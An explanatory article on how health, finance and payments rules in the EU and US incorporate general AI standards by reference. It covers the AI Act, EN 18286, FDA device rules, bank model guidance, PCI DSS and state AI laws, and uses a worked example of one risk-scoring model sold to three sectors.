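# The hazards of incorporating one AI safety standard by reference into health, finance and payments law

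## What does it mean for a law to incorporate a standard by reference?

Lawmakers incorporate a document by reference when they cite a document that someone else has written and make it binding, instead of printing its technical requirements in full. The document is usually a standard, which is a published set of requirements or methods that is voluntary until a law gives it effect. Governments have long done this for buildings, workplaces and consumer products. In the 2020s, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States also began to attach legal consequences to artificial intelligence standards.

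Incorporation by reference is tempting for AI because a hospital, a bank and a payment firm may all buy the same system, though each answers to a different regulator with its own rules. Lawmakers can write AI requirements into each sector's rules separately, or they can have all the rules refer to one general AI standard, meaning a standard for AI systems in any sector. A shared standard saves each regulator from drafting its own requirements and gives vendors one set to meet, but all three sectors then depend on a text that none of their regulators wrote.

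Most standards come from standards bodies. These are private non-profit organisations that convene mainly industry members to settle technical questions, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Governments sometimes write standards too, and a few are very detailed. The US federal standard for child car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies that the test dummies' clothes be washed at 71 to 82 °C.

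Building codes are a simple example. A city council usually passes a short ordinance adopting a model code instead of working out details like step heights itself. It might adopt the 2021 edition of the International Building Code, which is published by a private association, the International Code Council. A builder whose stairs are steeper than the code allows then breaks city law, even if the ordinance doesn't mention stairs.

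### Degrees of legal effect

A legal reference is any provision that gives a standard legal effect. Incorporation by reference is the strongest kind because it makes the standard a binding part of the law, so a breach of the standard is a breach of the law. City building codes work this way, as do many rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which often cites documents from the American National Standards Institute.

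A weaker form of incorporation is the presumption of conformity, which the EU chose for AI. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets broad requirements for high-risk systems: providers must manage risk, govern their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Harmonised standards are European standards, written at the European Commission's request, that turn such requirements into technical specifications. Under Article 40 of the Act, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, regulators must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it is built to a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's gazette, the Official Journal.

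A provider that hasn't followed a cited standard has to show that its system satisfies the law, but once it has followed one, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Because authorities can still do so with evidence, the Commission overstates the effect when it says elsewhere that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 40 also grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", so a standard with no clause about human oversight gives a provider no help on that requirement.

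A harmonised standard is therefore voluntary, and EU law does not incorporate it in the strict American sense. A provider may ignore it and prove compliance another way, which a firm bound by an American incorporated standard normally cannot do. The practical effect can be much the same, though, because a provider that uses another method must defend it line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, and the assessor has little to compare it with. The presumption of conformity also holds in liability cases, according to *AI standardisation*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

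The EU's Court of Justice went further in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), where it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should be able to read the law for free. Harmonised standards are therefore part of the law even though following them is optional. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about their legal status among the problems that led the Commission to propose new rules.

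A safe harbour is a weaker form of pressure. It protects a firm from liability if the firm follows a named standard, but it does not require the firm to follow the standard or establish that the firm's product is lawful. In cybersecurity, for example, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business that suffers a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks. A business with no such programme commits no offence under that Act, but it cannot use the defence.

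Guidance is the weakest form of reference. A regulator may mention a standard in a handbook or an explanatory letter as one example of good practice, without stating any legal consequence. This can still matter because courts sometimes use standards as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that compliance can shield a company for that reason. The protection is partial. The institute draws a comparison with medical malpractice trials, where a doctor who followed the applicable standard may still have to answer expert witnesses about whether the treatment was reasonable.

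### Dated and undated references

Standards bodies revise their standards, so a law that cites one has to settle which edition applies. A dated reference fixes one edition. A city that adopted the 2021 building code keeps the 2021 text after the International Code Council publishes a 2024 edition, until the city council votes again. An undated reference adopts whatever edition is current, so the legal requirement changes on the day the standards body publishes a revision, without any vote or rulemaking.

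A dated reference keeps the decision with the lawmaker, but the law can fall behind the technology. An undated reference avoids that lag by letting a body outside government change what the law requires, which is why legal systems restrict it.

### The procedure in the United States

Federal agencies that incorporate a standard by reference must follow Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules. Part 51 exists because, under the Freedom of Information Act, the government generally cannot hold people to a rule it has not published. The Act treats outside material as published if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register, who runs the government's daily gazette, approves the incorporation.

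Section 51.9 of the eCFR, *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, requires the agency to use the words "incorporated by reference". The agency must also give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, make clear that the document is a requirement, and state where people can examine it and obtain copies. A general reference to "industry standards" would meet almost none of these requirements.

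American federal references are also dated by default, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation to the approved edition. An agency that wants to use a newer edition has to amend its own rule, as the workplace regulator often does when the standards it cites change.

Access to incorporated standards has been contentious because standards bodies commonly sell their documents, and a single one can cost hundreds of pounds. In response, the Office of the Federal Register's 2014 rule, *Incorporation by Reference*, required agencies to describe in the preamble to each rule what they did to make the material reasonably available. The current text, in the eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?*, also requires a summary of the material. Neither provision requires agencies to make the standard free.

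Federal agencies cite outside standards so often because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be inconsistent with law or impractical. An agency that departs from this must explain why to the White House budget office. Part 51 and the 1995 Act bind only federal agencies, so states and cities follow their own rules when they cite a standard.

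### The procedure in the European Union

The European method dates from 1985, when the "New Approach" limited product legislation to essential requirements and left technical detail to standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this product-safety model, unlike earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

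The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the legal provisions that need support and sets deadlines. For high-risk AI it issued a request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, covering ten areas that include risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies. Their joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, draws its experts from national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and do not vote or draft. Each draft then goes through a public enquiry and a formal vote by the national bodies.

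An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to the articles of the law. Bisconti and Galisai write that a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and raises the risk of litigation. The Commission then assesses the finished standard. It often uses outside consultants, but for AI it chose its own staff, and about a dozen officials practised in February 2025 by reviewing every draft. One problem they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the final text passes, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

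Even a finished harmonised standard has no legal effect until that citation. Afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the drafting stage, saying that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a committee questionnaire. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not yet EU law, so the Court's reasoning on public access does not apply to them. On that reading, the right of free access begins only when the text is settled, and the public enquiry is the main opportunity to see and comment on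 a draft before then. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) sided at least partly with the critics.

The procedure may soon change. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that includes firmer deadlines and free public repositories and is estimated to cut average drafting time from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to it.

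### Management systems and performance thresholds

The effect of a legal reference depends on what the standard requires. A management-system standard governs how an organisation assigns responsibility, identifies risks, keeps records and schedules reviews. Other standards set performance thresholds for the product itself. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, sets a threshold by treating a hiring procedure as suspect when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A firm could satisfy a management-system standard by measuring that ratio every month and documenting the result, even if the result were 60%.

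The general AI standards that matter most here are of the first sort, or close to it.

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and give the management system different purposes.

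The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to internal governance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists characteristics of trustworthy AI but no specific tests, because it is meant to fit any technology and any use.

EN 18286 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. It was the first standard written for the Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect.

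Thresholds can come from a sector profile, a document that adds one sector's limits and tests to a general standard. Bisconti and Galisai favour this approach, in which the general standard supplies the test methods and a profile for clinical use, for example, sets the minimum sensitivity. The approach works only in sectors that have a profile.

### One model, three buyers

In a fictional case, a vendor sells one AI model that reads a person's records and returns a risk score. A hospital uses the score to decide which emergency patients to see first, a bank uses it to assess loan applicants, and a payment firm uses it to stop fraudulent transactions. The rules for all three sectors refer to the same general AI standard, Standard G. This management-system standard requires the vendor to identify risks, test the model before release, keep logs and review every significant change, but it sets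 no thresholds.

| Buyer | Use of the model | Legal reference to Standard G |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Triage aid | Binding text, dated: the vendor must meet the 2026 edition |
| Bank | Credit assessor | Presumption of conformity, dated: a model that meets the 2026 edition is presumed sound |
| Payment firm | Fraud screen | Safe harbour, undated: no fines for wrongly blocked payments if the screen meets the current edition |

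Suppose the vendor skips the pre-release test. The hospital's triage aid becomes unlawful, even if no patient is harmed. The bank loses the presumption that its credit model is sound and has to prove it by other means, which it may be able to do. The payment firm has broken no rule, but it can now be fined if its screen blocks honest customers.

Suppose instead that the vendor follows every clause and the model still performs badly. The hospital has complied with the rule that cites Standard G, so its regulator must look to other health law for a remedy. The bank's supervisor can rebut the presumption with evidence. The payment firm keeps its protection, so the reference that put the least pressure on a firm to adopt the standard gives the most protection to a firm that has adopted it.

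In 2028 the standards body publishes a second edition with stricter testing. The payment firm must comply with the new edition immediately to stay protected, while the hospital and the bank remain on the 2026 text. The vendor's one model now has to satisfy both editions.

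## Which health, finance and payments rules already point to an AI standard?

No law in force in December 2026 uses one general AI standard to bind or protect a hospital, a bank and a payment firm at once, as happens with Standard G in the example. The European Union has a single AI law for every sector and is adding harmonised standards to support it. American regulators mostly still cite the documents they already used, several of which predate modern machine learning.

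### How the EU's AI Act reaches each sector

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if a product law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems with an intended use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or access to essential services.

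Medical devices take the first route. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients or choose treatments usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. That requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(1) does not cover low-risk software that manufacturers may certify themselves.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law, to products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, diagnostic tests, toys and lifts. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft. EU lawmakers instead build matching requirements into the rules for those sectors.

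Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a device maker still goes through only one assessment. The notified body checks the Act's requirements, including those for the maker's quality management system, as part of the medical device procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave existing notified bodies for devices until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

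Credit scoring takes the second route, through Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but not models that score companies. Under Article 43(2), the provider checks its own system against the Act and signs a declaration, with no notified body involved. Because nobody outside the firm reviews that judgement before the sale, a harmonised standard may be the only external benchmark the provider uses.

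The same entry in Annex III excludes AI that detects financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. A payment firm's fraud screen is therefore not high-risk under this entry. The Act does not require its vendor to run a quality management system, so the vendor has no legal requirement to meet by following a harmonised standard for such systems.

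Under these rules, Europe would regulate the vendor's model differently for each of its three uses. As a fraud screen, it would be exempt from the high-risk duties. As a credit assessor, it would have to meet them, with the vendor declaring its own compliance. As a triage aid, it could fall under two sets of rules, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage and the software may also be a medical device. Under the Omnibus, a system covered by both would go through the medical device procedure.

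The classification depends on the purpose the vendor declares, so a score sold to a bank for both fraud checks and loan decisions would be high-risk because of the loans. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products.

### Overlap between the AI Act and product law

Makers of regulated products had duties on risk management, quality systems and incident reporting before the AI Act added its own. The Omnibus deals with this duplication in three ways, and how much a general AI standard matters depends on which one applies.

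The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some AI Act duties for products under Section A. It may do so only where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. It can limit Articles 9 to 15, which set the technical requirements, and Articles 17 to 25, which set the duties of providers and others in the supply chain. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027. Either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months.

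For medical devices, the obvious candidates for a limit are risk management and quality management, because device law already requires both. A limit would be harder to justify for the risks that recital 37 of the Omnibus treats as specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. If the Commission does limit the quality management duty, device makers will rely less on the AI standard that supports it and more on their own sector's standard. Article 2(13) does not apply to credit scoring, because it covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

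A second change, an addition to Article 40(2), requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. Under Recital 21, these documents should build on the harmonised standards already cited under both laws and reduce repeated testing and paperwork. A joint standard for medical AI would be close to a sector profile, since it could add the device sector's requirements to the general ones.

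However, Article 40(2) sets no delivery date, even though the recital calls for timely work. The documents need not be harmonised standards, so some may carry no presumption of conformity. The request covers only the product laws in Annex I and therefore leaves out banking and payments.

The third change moves machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will have a presumption of conformity under machinery law too.

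The European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery. Eleven product laws remain in Section A. The Commission separately proposed moving medical devices as well, in a December 2025 reform of the medical device rules. If lawmakers accept that, Europe's main link between a health rule and a general AI standard will run through device law instead of the AI Act.

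In a few Section A sectors, product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards in full. Where the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) now allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, which are otherwise voluntary, or specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the AI Act's technical requirements. Manufacturers of medical software that needs a certificate cannot skip the notified body.

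### What EN 18286:2026 requires

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The final wording may differ. Under the draft, a provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its systems, decides which systems the quality system covers, and writes a compliance strategy. It then assigns responsibilities, sets objectives, and makes sure staff are competent.

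The longest part of the draft covers the AI system's life cycle. The provider must define its stages, control design and development, verify and validate the system, manage its data and write the product documentation. After release, the provider must monitor the system in use, manage suppliers and changes, report serious incidents and correct failures. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights.

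EN 18286 looks much like other quality standards, but it defines quality differently. In the general ISO 9000 family, quality is the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* that quality here means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. All three work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. They add that the provider has to keep evidence for each AI system, so good company-wide policies are not enough.

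Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 on leadership, planning, support and internal review. On their reading, however, ISO/IEC 42001 does not address three things that Article 17 requires: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have much of the management structure in place but would still have to build the evidence for each product.

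EN 18286 is not a risk management system or a procedure for approving a product. Risk management, data governance and the other technical requirements have separate European standards, which were all still drafts in July 2026.

The European Commission gave EN 18286 legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The reference covers only the 2026 edition. Complying with the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 alone, so it does not show that a triage aid is accurate or that a credit model's training data are sound.

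The standard also reaches health and finance unevenly. Device makers commonly run a quality system under ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices, and the EU already cites the European version (the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment) under its device regulations. The draft of EN 18286 encourages device makers to work its requirements into their existing processes and doesn't require a second system.

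Banks that build their own credit models get more relief, because Article 17(4) of the AI Act treats a financial institution as having met most of the quality management duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. It must still meet the requirements for risk management, monitoring after release, and reporting serious incidents. The article also requires harmonised standards to be "taken into account", which is looser than a presumption of conformity. A technology vendor that sells a credit model to a bank is usually not a financial institution, so it carries the full duty and has the most reason to use EN 18286.

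A fraud-screen vendor could adopt the standard voluntarily, since its scope covers providers of AI systems generally. Naderi and colleagues checked each clause to see whether it would still work for a provider whose systems are not high-risk. They judged about 47% of the clauses assessable as written and another 37% usable after reinterpretation. The remaining 16% are the regulatory core, which has nothing to refer to without a high-risk system. A certificate would prove that the vendor has orderly processes, but not that its system conforms to the AI Act.

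### European payment rules

EU payments law sets limits for fraud screening in the legislation itself. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 generally requires two independent proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment firm may skip this step for a transaction that its monitoring finds low-risk, provided the firm's overall fraud rate for that type of payment stays within a fixed limit. For online card payments, the limit is 0.13% for transactions of up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500.

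Although the document's formal title includes the term "regulatory technical standards", it is binding EU legislation adopted by the Commission, not a standard written by a private body. It sets performance thresholds, which EN 18286 doesn't. It cites no AI standard, even though a machine-learning model often makes the judgement on which the exemption depends.

### American medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporates ISO 13485 by reference in its Quality Management System Regulation, which has required device manufacturers to follow the standard's 2016 edition since 2 February 2026. Federal rules require such a reference to specify the edition. The regulation covers companies that make diagnostic AI systems as well as those that make surgical gloves. But ISO 13485 was not written for AI, and it has no clauses on training data or on models that change after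 release.

The FDA's other method is recognition. Section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to recognise all or part of a standard from an established standards organisation. The agency publishes its recognitions in the Federal Register and in a searchable database. A manufacturer applying to market a device can then declare that the device conforms to the recognised standard, instead of submitting some of the evidence otherwise required. The declaration is voluntary, but falsifying one is illegal.

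Recognition is weaker than a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer can use a declaration to show that its method for a particular test was sound, but the FDA still decides for itself whether the device is safe and effective. The agency can also ask for the data behind the declaration.

Each entry in the database gives the standard's edition and shows whether the FDA recognises all of it or only certain clauses. When the agency recognises a newer edition, it usually accepts declarations of conformity to the old one for a transition period. This is still a dated reference, but the FDA can update it by notice, which takes less work than amending a regulation.

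The recognised standards that matter most to AI devices cover devices or medical software in general, including ISO 14971:2019 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the life cycle of medical software. The FDA also refers manufacturers to CR34971, a 2022 consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation that explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. The report extends a medical device standard to AI, whereas EN 18286 is a general AI standard that sectors are left to adapt.

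These FDA rules bind manufacturers, so a hospital that buys a triage aid does not have to follow ISO 13485. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a device, so the FDA's references to standards do not cover it.

### American bank guidance

For 15 years the main American document on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. It defined a model broadly, as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, so it covered credit scoring from the start. Banks had to develop models carefully, have people independent of the developers test them, and keep an inventory of the models in use. The agencies called the central idea "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough standing to get a model changed.

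The agencies wrote the principles in SR 11-7 themselves rather than pointing to an outside standard. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but examiners used it when they reviewed banks, which gave it much more force than its legal status suggests.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering. The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and puts more emphasis on matching effort to each model's risk. Like the earlier text, it is guidance and does not make compliance depend on any outside AI standard.

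The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies regard both as new and fast-changing. It covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. If a bank replaces that model with a system built on a large language model, the guidance no longer applies and the bank has to rely on its general duty to manage risk.

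Industry has partly filled the gap. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit that financial firms support, developed it with more than 100 institutions. The framework adapts the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to the financial sector through 230 control objectives. A firm works out how far it has adopted AI, then applies the objectives for that stage.

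This is the clearest American example of a sector profile built on a general AI standard. Its control objectives describe what a firm's processes should achieve, so they don't set a maximum error rate for a credit model. The framework isn't binding. A bank may use it to show an examiner that its controls are reasonable, but no rule gives the bank a presumption or a defence for using it.

### The card industry's security standard

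Payment firms have a much older shared standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets security requirements for any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its publisher is the PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded in 2006.

PCI DSS binds firms mostly through contracts. The card networks require compliance from the banks that handle merchants' card payments, and those banks pass the requirement on to merchants and processors. A firm that fails to comply may face charges or higher fees, and can eventually lose the ability to take cards. This works the same way in Europe and the United States and needs no legislation.

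A few American states have nevertheless put PCI DSS into law. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of the standard, and protects a compliant business from damages after a data breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Washington State shields a business from the cost of reissuing cards if an assessment in the year before the breach found it compliant. Ohio's Data Protection Act lists PCI DSS, but a business must also follow another recognised security framework to use the Act's legal defence.

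Minnesota's 2007 law instead bars businesses from keeping certain card data after a transaction. PCI DSS has the same rule, but the law does not make the standard itself binding.

The council consults member organisations before publishing a new version of PCI DSS, and it sets the date when the old one expires. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022, and the previous version, 3.2.1, remained valid until March 2024. Most of the new requirements were optional until 31 March 2025. Version 4.0.1, which corrected and clarified the text, became the only active version at the end of 2024. Each of these changes also changed what Nevada law required.

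PCI DSS is a security standard, so it applies to AI only indirectly. A fraud model that reads card numbers falls within its scope like any other software, and the firm must restrict access to it, log its use and fix its vulnerabilities. The standard contains no test of whether the model's predictions are right, so a model that wrongly blocks one honest customer in ten could pass.

### State AI laws that reward firms for following NIST or ISO

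Colorado's 2024 AI law was the most prominent attempt to connect a general AI standard to decisions in several sectors. It required firms that used high-risk AI for consequential decisions, such as those about health care, lending, housing and jobs, to run a risk management programme. The law used the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for that programme, and it gave a defence to a firm that followed one of them and found and cured its own violation.

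In May 2026, before the law took effect, the Colorado legislature replaced it with a narrower statute on automated decisions, which applies from January 2027. The new statute focuses on telling people when a system is involved, explaining adverse decisions and offering human review. It dropped the compulsory risk management programme and the credit for following NIST or ISO.

Texas still has such a provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits a short list of uses, including AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A firm escapes liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework.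 ISO/IEC 42001 seems to qualify as such a framework.

The reference is undated. Although the document is called a profile, it adapts the NIST framework to one technology, generative AI, rather than to a sector, and it makes no distinction between a hospital and a bank. It is an odd fit for credit scoring or fraud screening, where many models are not generative, though the option of using another recognised framework reduces the problem. Texas also defers to bank regulation by treating a federally insured bank that obeys banking law as complying with the Act's ban on unlawful discrimination.

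Montana's 2025 law on computing rights has a weaker requirement. Operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy that considers the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document, but they could consider the framework and still reject parts of it. A few state laws also accept designated federal standards in place of their own requirements.

### How close any jurisdiction comes to one standard

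| Rule | Standard cited | Edition | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | EN 18286 | 2026 | Presumption of conformity, for medical AI and credit scoring but not fraud detection |
| EU medical device regulations | EN ISO 13485 | 2016, amended 2021 | Presumption of conformity |
| EU rules on payment authentication | None | – | Fraud limits in the legislation itself |
| FDA quality regulation | ISO 13485 | 2016 | Binding text |
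| FDA device applications | ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and others | The edition in the FDA's database | A declaration replaces some evidence |
| US bank model risk guidance | None | – | Guidance |
| US card networks' contracts | PCI DSS | Current version | Contractual duty |
| Nevada payment card law | PCI DSS | Current version | Binding text and protection from damages |
| Texas AI law | NIST Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Most recent version | Defence against liability |

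The EU comes closest to a single standard with legal weight. A vendor could use EN 18286 to support its quality management duty for both a triage aid and a credit model, although it would need other standards, most of them unfinished, for everything else the AI Act requires. That duty would not cover a fraud detection model sold to a payments firm, because lawmakers chose to leave fraud detection off the Act's high-risk list. EN 18286 would also apply alongside ISO 13485 in health and bank governance rules in finance.

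Texas comes closest to a shared standard in breadth, because its law applies to AI in any sector. A hospital's vendor, a lender and a payment firm could each rely on the same NIST document. But the document protects them only under that law, which forbids very little, and a firm can choose a different framework. The three sectors have even less in common at the federal level, where a medical AI company follows ISO 13485, a bank follows its supervisors' own guidance, and a payment firm follows the card networks' rules.

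## What is gained when several sectors use one standard?

The vendor in the example sells one model but answers to three regulators, who ask for many of the same things. All three may want a log of the model's outputs, a test before release and a named person responsible for errors. With a shared standard, the vendor can do that common work once. Supporters also expect it to give people a common vocabulary, pool scarce expertise, close gaps between authorities and make it easier to sell abroad. Most of the evidence for these benefits is forecasts and assertions, although the case for less duplicated work is fairly strong.

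### Fewer repeated checks

Suppose regulators in health, finance and payments each write their own AI rule with 60 requirements. A vendor that sells to all three sectors then has to carry out 180 checks. If 40 of the 60 requirements are the same in every sector, a general AI standard can cover those 40 and each sector can keep its own 20. The vendor then needs 100 checks, 40 for the standard and 20 for each sector, which is 44% fewer. A fourth sector would add 20 checks instead of 60.

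These numbers are illustrative and based on every check costing the same. In practice, sector-specific checks may cost more, since a clinical study of a triage aid takes far more work than confirming that logs exist. If each sector-specific check costs three times as much as a common one, the shared route cuts the vendor's costs by 27%.

The most detailed official estimate of the savings from a shared standard comes from the FDA's adoption of ISO 13485. Many medical device makers used to follow two similar sets of quality rules, the FDA's 1996 regulation and the international standard that other countries' regulators used. In 2024 the FDA estimated, in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, that replacing its own text with ISO 13485 would save the industry about $540 million a year and cost about $8 million. Firms would prepare for inspections against one set of requirements,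 run one set of internal audits, train staff once and stop keeping some records that only the FDA required.

This was a forecast, made two years before the rule took effect. The FDA could not compare the old and new rules provision by provision, so its experts judged that firms following both would save 5% to 25% of their effort. Its economists assumed 10% and applied that to estimates of working hours from 1996. The 5% to 25% range gives an annual saving of $270 million to $1.35 billion. About 93% of the total comes from the part of the old regulation on product design, so an error in those hours would change the whole estimate.

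The gains are also uneven. The FDA estimates that nearly 20,000 establishments save money, three-quarters of them outside the United States, while 5,352 very small American establishments face a net cost. It assumed that these small establishments sell only at home and had never used ISO 13485, so they had no duplicated work to eliminate but still have to learn the new text. Similarly, an AI start-up that sells only to hospitals would gain little from sharing a standard with banks.

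The ISO 13485 case also differs from the AI question in that it concerns one sector in many countries rather than many sectors in one country. American finance offers a closer comparison, because several regulators ask the same firm about the same computer systems. The Cyber Risk Institute's cybersecurity framework, which predates its work on AI, reduced about 3,000 regulatory questions to about 277 statements, according to *The CRI Profile* from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's network for sharing information on cyber threats. Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0* reports that the industry coalition behind the first version hoped to cut banks' compliance workload on cyber risk by 49% to 73%, depending on the bank's size.

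Both figures come from the framework's backers, and neither measures hours saved. A statement may also take longer to answer than a question. Still, a reduction of more than ten to one would be hard to achieve unless the regulators' questions overlapped a good deal.

### Why the saving shrinks

The vendor needs only 100 checks if all three regulators read the 40 common requirements in the same way. American cybersecurity rules show how easily regulators can diverge. Four federal agencies share sensitive data with state governments, and each based its security rules for the states partly on the same NIST catalogue of controls. *Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements set a different value from those of at least one of the other three. For example, states had to keep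 audit records for ten years under the federal health insurance agency's rules, seven under the tax agency's and one under the FBI's.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. From the catalogue's 1,682 controls, GAO deliberately chose 616 that leave a value for each agency to fill in, so the percentages for the whole catalogue would be lower. GAO also counted any difference as a conflict, though a state can often satisfy every agency by following the strictest rule, such as keeping all audit records for ten years. But the state then pays to follow that rule everywhere, even for agencies that didn't think it necessary.

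Some of the differences were deliberate. The tax agency, for instance, had to reflect disclosure limits in tax law. But three of the four agencies admitted they had not coordinated their current requirements with the others, and most state security chiefs who answered GAO's survey reported extra time and cost as a result.

If the regulators in the vendor's three sectors fill in half of the common requirements differently, the vendor can do only 20 checks once and must do 40 in each sector. Using different editions also adds checks. In the example, only the payment firm moves to the 2028 edition. If the new edition changes ten of the common requirements so that one test cannot satisfy both editions, the vendor has to check those ten twice.

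| Arrangement | Checks done once | Checks repeated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate rules | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| One standard, same edition and same reading | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| One standard, ten requirements differ between editions | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| One standard, regulators fill in half of it differently | 20 | 120 | 140 |

Regulators can also adopt a standard and add to it. The FDA kept some of its own requirements where it considered ISO 13485 inadequate, as Hogan Lovells' *US device makers get 2 years to comply* explains. The agency also will not delegate its inspections for the foreseeable future, according to JD Supra's *In Search of Harmonization*. A device maker can therefore use one quality system but still has to show more than once that it complies. GAO found the same duplication in assessments of the states. None of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its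 assessments with the others, and several asked for the same documents. They spent about $45 million on these assessments over three years, though GAO did not estimate how much of that they could have saved.

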